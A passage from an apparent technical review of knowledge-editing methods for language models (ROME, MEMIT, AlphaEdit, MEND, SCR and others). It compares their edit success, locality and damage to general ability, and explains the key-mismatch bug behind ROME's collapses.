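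Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through over-attention, and that they suppress the old fact rather than erase it. For example, if an edit changes what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton, later attention layers pick up a strong "krypton" signal, which prevents "radium" from reaching the output.

To test whether different edits share a mechanism, they trained one mask to undo many of them. The masked matrix is

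W′ ⊙ K

where W′ is the edited matrix, K is a matrix of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entries in the same position. A zero removes a weight altogether instead of restoring its value from before the edit. Training rewarded masks that made the old object more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to the original. The ROME mask learned from 3,000 single edits and then faced 1,700 new ones with the same ten relations.

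| Editor | Model | Weights removed (%) | New edits reversed (%) | Original top answer restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

On ten relations that were not in its training data, the mask still reversed 77% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and 59% of those to LLaMA-3.2. The mask cannot simply have memorised the facts, so the edits must have something in common.

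For MEMIT, the percentage of weights removed refers to a single edited layer. Masking that layer alone reversed most edits, even though MEMIT had also changed other layers. The side effect that Anand traced in his layer ablation did not depend on any one layer in this way, so an edit and its side effects may depend on layers in different ways.

The mask also repaired some of the damage to general abilities. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In one collapsed model, perplexity fell from about 22 million to 55. But in LLaMA-3.2, where ROME had done little such damage, masking raised perplexity from 9.6 to 10.1.

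It is not very surprising that the old fact survives, because ROME changes only one matrix, so anything that weakens the update may let the old answer return. Removing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits. The learned mask is more selective, and most of the weights it removes are not among those ROME changed most.

### Attention weights and what they carry

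The link between the mask and over-attention is less certain. Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's output raised the score of the answer. In edited models, later attention layers contributed much more to the new answer than they had to the old one, and the mask removed this excess. But these contributions depend on both aₜ and uₜ. If the edit made "krypton" more prominent at Marie Curie's position, a head with unchanged attention weights would still carry more of it forward.

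Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. Middle and late attention layers did most to promote the new answer after ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and also with IKE, which does not change the weights. A large contribution from attention may therefore be a normal way for an answer to reach the last token, rather than a fault that editing introduces. The study measured contributions without changing attention in the edited models, so it does not settle which explanation is correct.

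Attention can also help bring back a fact that an edit was meant to replace. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied cases where an edited model returns to the old answer after a prompt such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. When they switched off the late attention heads that carried the old answer in a ROME-edited LLaMA-3, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36% and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. This is causal evidence that the old fact had survived the edit and that these heads helped bring it back. A remedy that weakened late attention indiscriminately could suppress both the old and new answers.

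### What this means for removing the side effect

To test whether edits depend on the weights that the mask removes, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without those weights.

Part of the drop may also come from holding weights at zero, regardless of what those weights do. ROME's formula uses the whole matrix to produce v*, so zeroing some of the weights changes the result. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison.

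Edit success stayed above 99% when SADR's penalty limited the excess attention. This suggests that not every edit needs all of its extra attention, so it may be possible to remove the side effect without removing the edit. However, the new answer became less probable on reworded prompts, which suggests a trade-off.

It is harder to make attention to the edited subject depend on the question. The model should use the Eiffel Tower's new location when asked where the tower is, but not when asked about its colour. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that edits often link the subject directly to the new object, largely regardless of the words between them. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods tested failed such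 negated prompts on all four datasets. Penalising attention drift weakens this shortcut but does not teach the model when the new fact is relevant.

### A small model of a ring-shaped world

While the attention experiments follow individual answers, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, asked how an edit affects the arrangement of many facts at once. They built an artificial world of 2,048 entities and placed all of them on each of three rings, in a different random order on each. The relations link each entity to those one to four steps away on a ring, clockwise or anticlockwise. If entity 2 follows entity 1 on a ring, the model should also be able to infer that entity 1 comes before entity 2.

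They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It recalled 94–99% of the facts on each ring and was 79–94% accurate when combining two relations in ways it had not seen. Its internal representations also formed rings, with neighbouring entities close together. This suggests that it had learnt the structure of the world as well as the separate facts.

To measure how far an edit distorts this geometry, the researchers compared the distances between every pair of entities:

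R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D and D′ are the tables of distances before and after the edit. R is zero if all the distances stay the same. Nishi and colleagues call severe distortion "representation shattering".

They then made false edits that moved an answer one to four steps from its correct place. The table shows the effect on a ring that did not contain the edited fact or any of the facts the editor was meant to protect. The distortion scores appear to be percentages.

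| Editor | Accuracy lost (points), 1 step | Accuracy lost, 2 steps | Accuracy lost, 4 steps | Distortion, 2 steps | Distortion, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Both measures rose sharply from one step to two. After two steps, distortion kept growing with ROME but hardly changed with the other editors, even though their accuracy kept falling. The claim that distortion grows with distance therefore holds mainly for the first extra step.

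Accuracy also fell, by about 22 points on average, when the researchers used ROME to correct facts that the model had learnt wrongly instead of inserting false ones. Across these edits, differences in distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905).

This close relationship does not hold across editors. A two-step ROME edit and a four-step AlphaEdit edit reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, but the ROME edit caused three times as much distortion. R must therefore leave out something that affects accuracy.

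Nishi and colleagues consider their experiments, which varied the distance of the new answer, compelling evidence, though not formal proof, that distortion causes the loss of accuracy. But the experiments did not control distortion directly. A more distant answer may need a larger change to the layer's output, which could damage both the geometry and the accuracy. A more direct test would restore the original geometry in an edited model and check whether accuracy recovered, as the patching experiments did for attention.

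### Months and cities in pretrained models

LLaMA-3 8B also represents the months of the year as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to edit the model to give false answers about the calendar. For example, the month eight months after January is September, but they changed the answer to August, July or June. They made 36 edits, in batches of four, for each distance between the false answer and the true one. The ring became more distorted as the false answers moved further from the truth, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, gradually declined.

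This experiment shows that the pattern can occur in a large pretrained model, but its edits were unusual. All 36 contradicted the order of the months, whereas most sets of edits concern largely unrelated facts. The ring became similarly distorted in Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter model without attention heads, so over-attention cannot explain the distortion there.

The evidence from single edits is weaker. The researchers used ROME to move each of 25 European cities to another country in GPT-2 XL. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representations caused only about 15% more distortion, on average, than moving it to the closest one. The representations of the countries and cities also did not form the clear tree that their real relationships would suggest.

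Later work has tried to protect geometry during editing. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared representations of 1,000 factual prompts in LLaMA-3 8B before and after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The representations shifted markedly with AlphaEdit but much less with DeltaEdit, the paper's own editor. *ManiEdit* (2026) is similarly designed to move only a small part of the learned geometry. If such editors also preserve ability, that would fit the shattering hypothesis, but it would not show that geometry is the cause, because the editors change many things at once.

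### From small models to large ones

It is often unclear which facts should change after an edit to a pretrained model. In an artificial world, the researcher knows every fact and every correct inference, so the ring experiment can show that a single edit can disrupt logically unrelated knowledge.

Edits usually do less damage in large models. A two-step ROME edit lowered the small model's accuracy on an unrelated ring by 67 points, while a typical single ROME edit leaves most of a large model's unrelated answers intact. This may be largely because the small model represents each token with only 24 numbers, compared with 4,096 in LLaMA-3 8B, so the representations of its 2,048 entities have to overlap far more.

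The damage from ROME also varies among small models. In Takahashi and colleagues' models, it mainly affected facts about the edited subject, whereas in the ring world it affected all three rings about equally. How widely the damage spreads evidently depends on the size of the model and on how the facts are related.

The location of facts may not transfer from small models to large ones either. *Behemoth* (2026), which also trained models on synthetic facts, found that ROME worked best in the first layer, whereas Meng and colleagues' tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to the middle layers. Small models are more useful for suggesting mechanisms than for predicting which layer to edit or how much damage an edit will do.

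## Side-by-side comparisons of editing methods

A good damage score means little without the edit success rate from the same run, because an editing method that changes nothing causes no damage. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues compared four fine-tuning methods on LLaMA-3 8B. After editing, the model had the highest benchmark average (57%) with RoseLoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains very few weights, but only 1% of RoseLoRA's zsRE edits succeeded.

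Paraphrase generalisation matters too. An editor that responds only to the exact wording of a stored question will have excellent locality, because it doesn't change the model's answers to nearly all other prompts, but it will be of little use to people who ask the question in their own words.

### Results by family

The table below combines three sets of experiments from 2026. The rows on unrelated questions come from Ren and colleagues, who counted how many the model answered correctly. The rows on five benchmarks come from Jeong and colleagues, who averaged scores on mathematics, exam questions, trivia, sentiment and translation. The MMLU rows come from Anand.

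LocFT-BF is the fine-tuning recipe that Yang and colleagues recommend. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) stores new facts as text, retrieves those that seem relevant to a question, and adds them to the prompt. All scores are percentages.

| Family | Editor | Model | Edits | Edit success | Measure of damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LocFT-BF | LLaMA-3 8B | 3,000 zsRE | 99.9 | Five benchmarks | 62.1 | 62.1 |
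| Fine-tuning | LocFT-BF | LLaMA-3 8B | 3,000 CounterFact | 99.8 | Five benchmarks | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| Meta-learned | MEND | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 10 zsRE | 0 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 0 |
| Locate-then-edit | ROME | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 50 zsRE | 2 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 0 |
| Locate-then-edit | MEMIT | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 500 zsRE | 71 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 11 |
| Locate-then-edit | MEMIT | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1,000 zsRE | 0 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 0 |
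| Locate-then-edit | MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 CounterFact | 100 | MMLU | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-then-edit | AlphaEdit | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1,000 zsRE | 74 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 10 |
| Locate-then-edit | AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 CounterFact | 100 | MMLU | 62.8 | 27.5 |
| Locate-then-edit | AlphaEdit | LLaMA-3 8B | 3,000 CounterFact | 80.3 | Five benchmarks | 62.1 | 25.5 |
| Memory-based | GRACE | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Over 1,000 zsRE | 60 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 11 |
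| Memory-based | SCR | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Over 1,000 zsRE | 84 | Unrelated questions | 14 | 16 |

Results vary as much within a family of methods as between families. After 1,000 edits, MEMIT had destroyed LLaMA-3.1's general abilities but lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about two points. This difference may be due more to batching than to the model. Anand edited Qwen in ten batches of 100 facts, while Ren and colleagues edited LLaMA-3.1 one fact at a time.

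### Ten editors and a retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods drawn from every family. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and ran further checks on LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen3-14B. The models wrote their own answers, which a larger language model judged. Its judgments matched human ones on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

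The next table gives the zsRE results for the reasoning model as percentages. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA, and FT-L fine-tunes a single layer.

| Editor | Edit success, single | Edit success, sequential | Paraphrases, single | Paraphrases, sequential | Unrelated questions, single | Unrelated questions, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 42 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
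| RECT | 37 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 24 | 35 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| FT-L | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AdaLoRA | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| WISE | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| GRACE | 31 | 38 | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 | 84 | 90 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Ren and colleagues measure locality as the percentage of unrelated questions the model answers correctly, rather than the percentage whose answers stay the same. The unedited model scored only 15.5%, so AlphaEdit's 13.5% after single edits is a small loss, while its 8.0% after the full sequence is about half the unedited score. The round numbers suggest that the test used 100 edits and 200 unrelated questions. If so, the unedited model answered only 31 questions correctly, and a difference of two points is four questions.

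GRACE kept all of the model's right answers to unrelated questions, but it produced the new answer for only 3% of reworded questions, the same as the unedited model. It attaches each new answer to a small region around the stored question's internal representation, and reworded questions mostly fall outside that region. On the same test, SCR scored 90% on reworded questions with no loss on unrelated ones.

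Ren and colleagues found larger losses from single edits than other studies would suggest. In their tests, one ROME edit removed four-fifths of the right answers, whereas in *The Mirage of Model Editing* one edit preserved 92% of LLaMA-3's unrelated answers. The two studies used different models and questions, and Ren and colleagues' questions may be closer to the edited facts.

Two averages also measure how well the edited reasoning model could still reason. The first, in the mathematics column, covers five sets of problems. The second covers GPQA-Diamond (very difficult science questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

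| Editor | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | Science and exams, 10 edits | Science and exams, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| ROME | 50.7 | 0 | 49.1 | 0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0 | 50.4 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RECT's apparent loss in mathematics after ten edits probably comes from a copying error. Its published scores on two of the five problem sets are both 33.02, but every other working model scored about twice as high on the second set as on the first. If RECT's score on the second set were typical, its average would be about 52, slightly better than ROME's.

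After ten ROME edits, the model's score fell by about a third on GPQA-Diamond but only 3% on ARC-Challenge, so early damage can go undetected on easier tests. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the GPQA-Diamond score fell from 28.8% to 24.8%, a difference of eight questions out of 198 that could be chance.

Ren and colleagues conclude that editing a model's weights consistently damages its core abilities. AlphaEdit is a partial exception, since 100 edits with it damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts but not its reasoning.

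In another experiment, a model with edited weights performed worse than the unedited model even when the new facts were in the prompt. Ren and colleagues gave retrieved facts to both the unedited LLaMA-3.1 and a version edited with AlphaEdit on the whole zsRE set. On questions that required a further inference from a new fact, the unedited model scored 46.4% and the edited one 26.8%. On direct questions, their scores were close, at 84.4% and 81.9%. This fits Anand's finding that editing makes models worse at using documents.

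### Weekly updates to medical knowledge

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on real changes in medical evidence. Each update compares two cancer treatments for a particular condition, and the answer is "superior", "inferior" or "no difference". The study applied 283 updates from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, two of them specialised for medicine. Before the updates, the models answered 35% of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing.

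Locality questions were about a different condition in the same branch of oncology. Separate tests covered general competence, such as factual knowledge, reasoning and other languages. The first three numeric columns show changes in percentage points, averaged over the five models, and the last shows the share of competence lost.

| Family | Editor | Updated question | Reworded question | Locality | Competence lost (%) |
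|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-then-edit | MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −27 | 35.5 |
| Locate-then-edit | AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −38 | 78.7 |
| Memory-based | GRACE | +46 | +1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Memory-based | MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +2 | 4.6 |
| Memory-based | WISE | +14 | +7 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Memory-based | IKE | +51 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | −6 | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuning | SEEKR | +64 | +51 | −4 | 3.5 |
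| Retrieval | BM25 | +11 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

MEMOIR stores edits in extra parameters that it activates for related prompts. O-LoRA and SEEKR are versions of LoRA designed to reduce forgetting, and SEEKR also rehearses earlier examples. BM25 is a standard search method that matches words.

AlphaEdit did the most damage and learnt nothing on average, so successful edits don't explain its damage. MEMOIR and the two LoRA methods learnt most of the updates, including reworded versions, with little measured harm, so an editor can have a low damage score without being as narrow as GRACE.

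The small losses in the last column may be partly noise. Thede and colleagues counted declines on individual tests but replaced improvements with zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive loss. They also tested GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE on fewer questions. They assigned IKE and BM25 a loss of zero without measuring it, because these methods don't change the weights.

The average losses from O-LoRA and SEEKR are also not evenly spread across the five models, because both methods did serious harm only to Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3. With O-LoRA, locality fell by 30 points on that model but by less than two on each of the others. SEEKR's average loss came entirely from the same model.

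The models learned the updates but could not use them well. When Thede and colleagues reversed the order of the two treatments, SEEKR's gain fell to 27 points and MEMOIR's to 14. No editor produced a meaningful gain when the model had to recommend a treatment in its own words.

### Fine-tuning with a better recipe

LocFT-BF trains on the edits in mini-batches, makes repeated passes over the full set, and changes only selected weights. To select them, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B separately at 160 locations, five in each of its 32 layers. Editing early layers generalised better to paraphrases, while editing later layers better preserved general ability. They prioritised general ability and chose the second feed-forward matrix in layer 22.

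Changing the order of training does not by itself prevent damage. In a test of 1,000 zsRE edits to Mistral-7B, FT-M either trained on one fact at a time or passed repeatedly over the full set, still updating the weights after each example. The repeated passes raised edit success from 41% to 100%, but the model's benchmark average fell slightly, from 18.1% to 15.6%.

Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF can handle 100,000 edits, and models with 72 billion parameters, without sacrificing general ability. Jeong and colleagues tested the method separately with 3,000 edits, and their results support this claim for the zsRE dataset but not for CounterFact. On LLaMA-3, the average benchmark score was unchanged after the zsRE edits but fell by a third after the CounterFact edits.

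Editing reduced locality even when it did not lower benchmark scores. After the zsRE edits, only 51% of the model's token predictions on unrelated prompts matched the original model's, and after the CounterFact edits only 1.9% did. Yang and colleagues' own experiments on training order and layer choice could not reveal this problem because they measured edit success, generalisation and benchmark scores, but not locality.

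The falsehoods in CounterFact may be harder to insert without side effects because the unedited model gives many of their answers a very low probability. Jeong and colleagues found some support for this on CounterFact, where a penalty that protects other possible answers improved locality by 46 points for the least probable answers and by 33 points for the most probable. They did not find this pattern on zsRE.

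Their own editor, KLOD, keeps LocFT-BF's procedure but changes what it optimises:

L = L_odds + 0.6 L_other + 1.2 L_prefix

L_odds rewards raising the probability of each token of the new answer only until it reaches a threshold α, normally 0.85, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing it towards 1. L_other penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens at the same position, and L_prefix penalises changed predictions earlier in the prompt.

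The threshold gives direct control over the trade between damage and generalisation. The table shows LLaMA-3 after 3,000 CounterFact edits, in per cent.

| Editor | Paraphrases | Locality | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD, α = 0.85 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| KLOD, α close to 1 | 62.4 | 19.5 | 57.7 |

Pushing KLOD's new answers towards certainty raised its paraphrase score by 15 points but lowered its locality score by 25. A better method can still improve both. With the higher threshold, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on all three measures. On Qwen2.5-7B, it also did so with the lower threshold, though only narrowly on the benchmarks.

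Most of the improvement in locality came from the L_other penalty. Without it, KLOD's locality at the lower threshold was only 9.2%. With the lower threshold and neither penalty, locality was 2.0%, hardly better than LocFT-BF's.

LocFT-BF and KLOD also had the advantage of training on all 3,000 facts together, unlike AlphaEdit and ROME.

### Why studies disagree about AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit left reasoning scores intact in Ren and colleagues' tests, but in Anand's tests it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy to chance level. The number of edits explains much of this conflict. Ren and colleagues measured reasoning after 100 edits, while the drop to chance in Anand's tests came after 1,000. After 100 edits, Anand's models scored between 61.8% and 63.3% on MMLU, compared with 62.8% before editing, so the two studies agree at 100 edits.

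At 1,000 edits, the result depended heavily on details of the run. Anand applied the same facts in three orders and varied a setting labelled "b50" or "b200".

| AlphaEdit run | MMLU after 100 edits (%) | MMLU after 1,000 edits (%) | Perplexity after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 62.5 | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| Second order | 63.0 | 24.5 | 1,766 |
| Third order | 63.3 | 51.8 | 15.3 |
| b50 | 61.8 | 22.8 | 63.1 |
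| b200 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 11.9 |

The labels almost certainly refer to batch size. The b200 run gave exactly the same results as the first run after 100 edits, as would happen if both wrote those 100 facts in a single update. On this reading, AlphaEdit needed 20 updates to write 1,000 facts in batches of 50 and five in batches of 200. The larger batches did far less damage. A single run would have made AlphaEdit look either severely damaging or fairly safe, depending on the order and batch size.

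Results also depend on the model being edited. On LLaMA-2 and Mistral, Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edit success fell to almost zero over the full zsRE sequence with either of two penalties on the size of the update. On LLaMA-3, the better penalty depended on the number of edits. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased edit success over the full sequence from 37% to 67%, but lowered it for single edits from 87% to 65%.

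The choice of metric hides some of the remaining damage. Ren and colleagues describe AlphaEdit's performance on LLaMA-3.1 as stable over the full sequence, but they did not test reasoning beyond 100 edits. Jeong and colleagues ran benchmarks on a closely related model after 3,000 edits. The model's average score fell from 62.1% to 35.3% with zsRE edits and further with CounterFact edits, although edit success was above 80% on both. Good edit success on LLaMA-3.1 after 1,000 edits is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning is intact.

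The number of edits does not easily explain the MedKIT results, in which AlphaEdit did severe damage with 283 facts and 48 updates. Thede and colleagues had also tuned its hyperparameters separately for each model. The reason may be the content of the edits. All the MedKIT updates involve the same kind of question and have one of only three answers, so their effects on other facts are more likely to be in the same direction and add up.

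A second test by Thede and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. On WikiBigEdit, a varied set of changes to Wikidata facts, MEMIT reduced locality by only 1.9 points across two of the same models, compared with 30 points on MedKIT. They scored the two tests differently and did not run AlphaEdit on WikiBigEdit, so the explanation remains untested.

### Why studies disagree about MEND

Results for MEND conflict more sharply. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, LLaMA-2's benchmark scores stayed flat through 1,000 MEND edits, but Ren and colleagues found that ten MEND edits reduced the scores of LLaMA-3.1 and the DeepSeek reasoning model to zero.

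The number of edits cannot explain the difference, because the undamaged model had received 100 times as many. The choice of model cannot explain it either, because Ren and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 chat, on which the earlier study had found stable scores, and MEND's edits reduced its scores to zero by the end of the sequence. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 107 ordinary CounterFact edits with MEND ruined the base version of LLaMA-2.

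A difference in metrics is also unlikely, because damage that severe would have shown up on MMLU.

The remaining possible explanation is the implementation, since MEND depends on a trained network and two versions of that network can produce updates of very different sizes. MEND's effect also varied widely across models in Ren and colleagues' single edits. On DeepSeek's model, 36% of edits succeeded and the score on unrelated questions fell by a third. On LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen3-14B, fewer than 2% succeeded and the score hardly changed, so MEND looked safe there mainly because its edits had almost no effect.

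A sequence of weak edits can still damage a model. MEND's full sequence reduced every score to zero on both of these larger models. Its network is trained to make small, safe updates to the original weights, but after a few edits the weights are no longer like those it was trained on. Explaining the flat scores on LLaMA-2 would require knowing how far the weights moved and how many edits still worked after all 1,000 had been made.

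### What memory-based editors cost instead

Methods that leave the original weights unchanged can still fail to retrieve the right fact. SCR's edit success on LLaMA-3.1 fell from 97% with ten stored facts to 84% with the full zsRE set. With 1,000 stored facts, it correctly answered 76% of a set of edited questions when it retrieved one fact and 91% when it retrieved five.

zsRE is an easy case for retrieval, because the question and the stored fact usually name the same subject. MedKIT is harder, since its document collection contains decades of similar trials. BM25 placed the right document among its top three for only 40% of the updated questions. For requests to recommend a treatment, which do not name the treatments being compared, it almost never found the right one. When Thede and colleagues supplied the correct comparison directly, the gain on updated questions rose from 11 points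 to 60, so search was the main obstacle.

Adding text to the prompt can also change answers to unrelated questions. Ren and colleagues found that, after the full sequence of edits, 46% of SCR's answers to unrelated questions matched the unedited model's word for word, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE. Many of SCR's changes were probably harmless rewordings, because its accuracy on these questions hardly fell on most models.

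Storing edits outside the original weights does not always stop new edits from interfering with old ones. In MedKIT, MEMOIR's average gain was 47 points on the updates it had just received but 17 on earlier ones. The average gain for SEEKR, which rehearses old examples, fell from 51 to 30 points. GRACE's gains were smaller but did not decline.

Answers can also take longer. On LLaMA-3.1, SCR needed about 1.67 seconds per question and the model edited with AlphaEdit 0.83. AlphaEdit, however, spent 14 seconds on each edit, while adding a fact to SCR's memory took almost no time. SCR therefore uses less time in total until users have asked about 17 questions for every edit:

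14.07 / (1.67 − 0.83) ≈ 17

Thede and colleagues measured a much larger gap. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer a set of questions about one update, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for most other methods. Much of this gap arose because the fast program that ran the other models does not support the extra steps these three editors add. The Gemma models did not run reliably in that program either, so they were just as slow with every editor.

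## Predicting which edits will do damage

The best-understood harmful edits are the single ROME edits that made GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B collapse. In the two GPT models, the subject was almost always one common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". In LLaMA-2, names that end in a full stop, such as Joe Garagiola Sr. and Clint Murchison, Jr., made up most of the subjects. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang et al.) reported both patterns but left the cause for later work.

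Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently traced the collapses to the same mistake in ROME's code.

### Two versions of one key

ROME's published formula uses a single key for the subject, averaged over a number of random openings. The code used this average, k̄, in some places. In others it used the bare key k₀, which comes from the prompt with nothing in front of it:

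W' = W + (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)

For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. A collapse happens in four steps:

1. The subject is the first word of the prompt, which makes its bare key very different from its average key.
2. The denominator multiplies these two unlike vectors and comes out close to zero.
3. Dividing by it makes the weight change enormous.
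4. The layer's outputs for other keys shift so far that the model can no longer predict ordinary text.

If the average key were used in both places, the denominator would be k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, the squared length of the whitened key, which is always positive. When the average key is used in only one place, the denominator can be zero or negative.

The faulty update still gives the layer the intended output for the edited prompt, W'k₀ = v*, because the denominator cancels just as it does in the published formula. The error therefore affects everything except the edited fact.

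Yang and colleagues compared the collapse cases with 1,000 other CounterFact edits. The table gives the average size of the numerator and the denominator.

| Model | Edits | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse | 168.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | Normal | 79.9 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | Collapse | 140.3 | 0.04 |
| GPT-J | Normal | 88.7 | 12.78 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Collapse | 4.6 | 0.01 |
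| LLaMA-2 7B | Normal | 16.5 | 2.63 |

The denominators were more than 200 times smaller in the collapse cases. The numerators differed much less, and in LLaMA-2 they were smaller for the harmful edits.

### Why the first word has an unusual key

In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the keys of different first tokens are almost identical. Their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the subjects' keys looked normal.

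A position embedding is a vector that encodes where a token stands in the text. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding lowered the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2 XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, but made little difference in GPT-J. Position embeddings are therefore only part of the cause.

LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral survived the edits that ruined the GPT models because their tokenizers add a special start token before every text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed that start token, these models collapsed too.

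They did not investigate the names ending in a full stop, which account for only 21 CounterFact edits. Research on extreme activations suggests an explanation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few internal values can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In GPT-2 these values occur only at the first token, but in LLaMA-2 7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. According to *House of Cards* (2024), that full stop keeps its extreme values even when a start token precedes the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that such values give the token nearly the same representation, whatever the word was.

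If "Clint Murchison, Jr." opens the prompt, its full stop is the first in the text and should get this unusual representation. The random openings that Gupta and colleagues list as examples end in full stops, so the name's full stop is no longer the first when an opening precedes it. The bare and average keys would then differ, as they do for a first word in GPT-2 XL. Neither ROME study tested this explanation. If it is correct, openings without full stops or line breaks would prevent these collapses.

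### Using one key throughout

Both groups fixed the code by using the average key everywhere. Yang and colleagues call their version C-ROME, and Gupta and colleagues call theirs r-ROME. The next table shows the highest perplexity that Yang and colleagues report for each set of single edits.

| Model | Unedited | ROME, collapse cases | C-ROME, collapse cases | ROME, normal cases | C-ROME, normal cases |
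|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 | 36.7 | 33.6 |

The paper's appendix gives a higher maximum perplexity for ROME on GPT-2 XL, 179,186, without explaining the difference. Both figures are far above the collapse threshold of 1,000, while models edited with C-ROME stayed close to their original perplexity in every case.

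The fix has a cost, because C-ROME mostly failed to make the edits that used to cause collapse. Its edit success on them was 5% for GPT-2 XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for LLaMA-2. The equation shows why. C-ROME attaches the new value to the average key, so the bare prompt receives only this fraction of the change:

(k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

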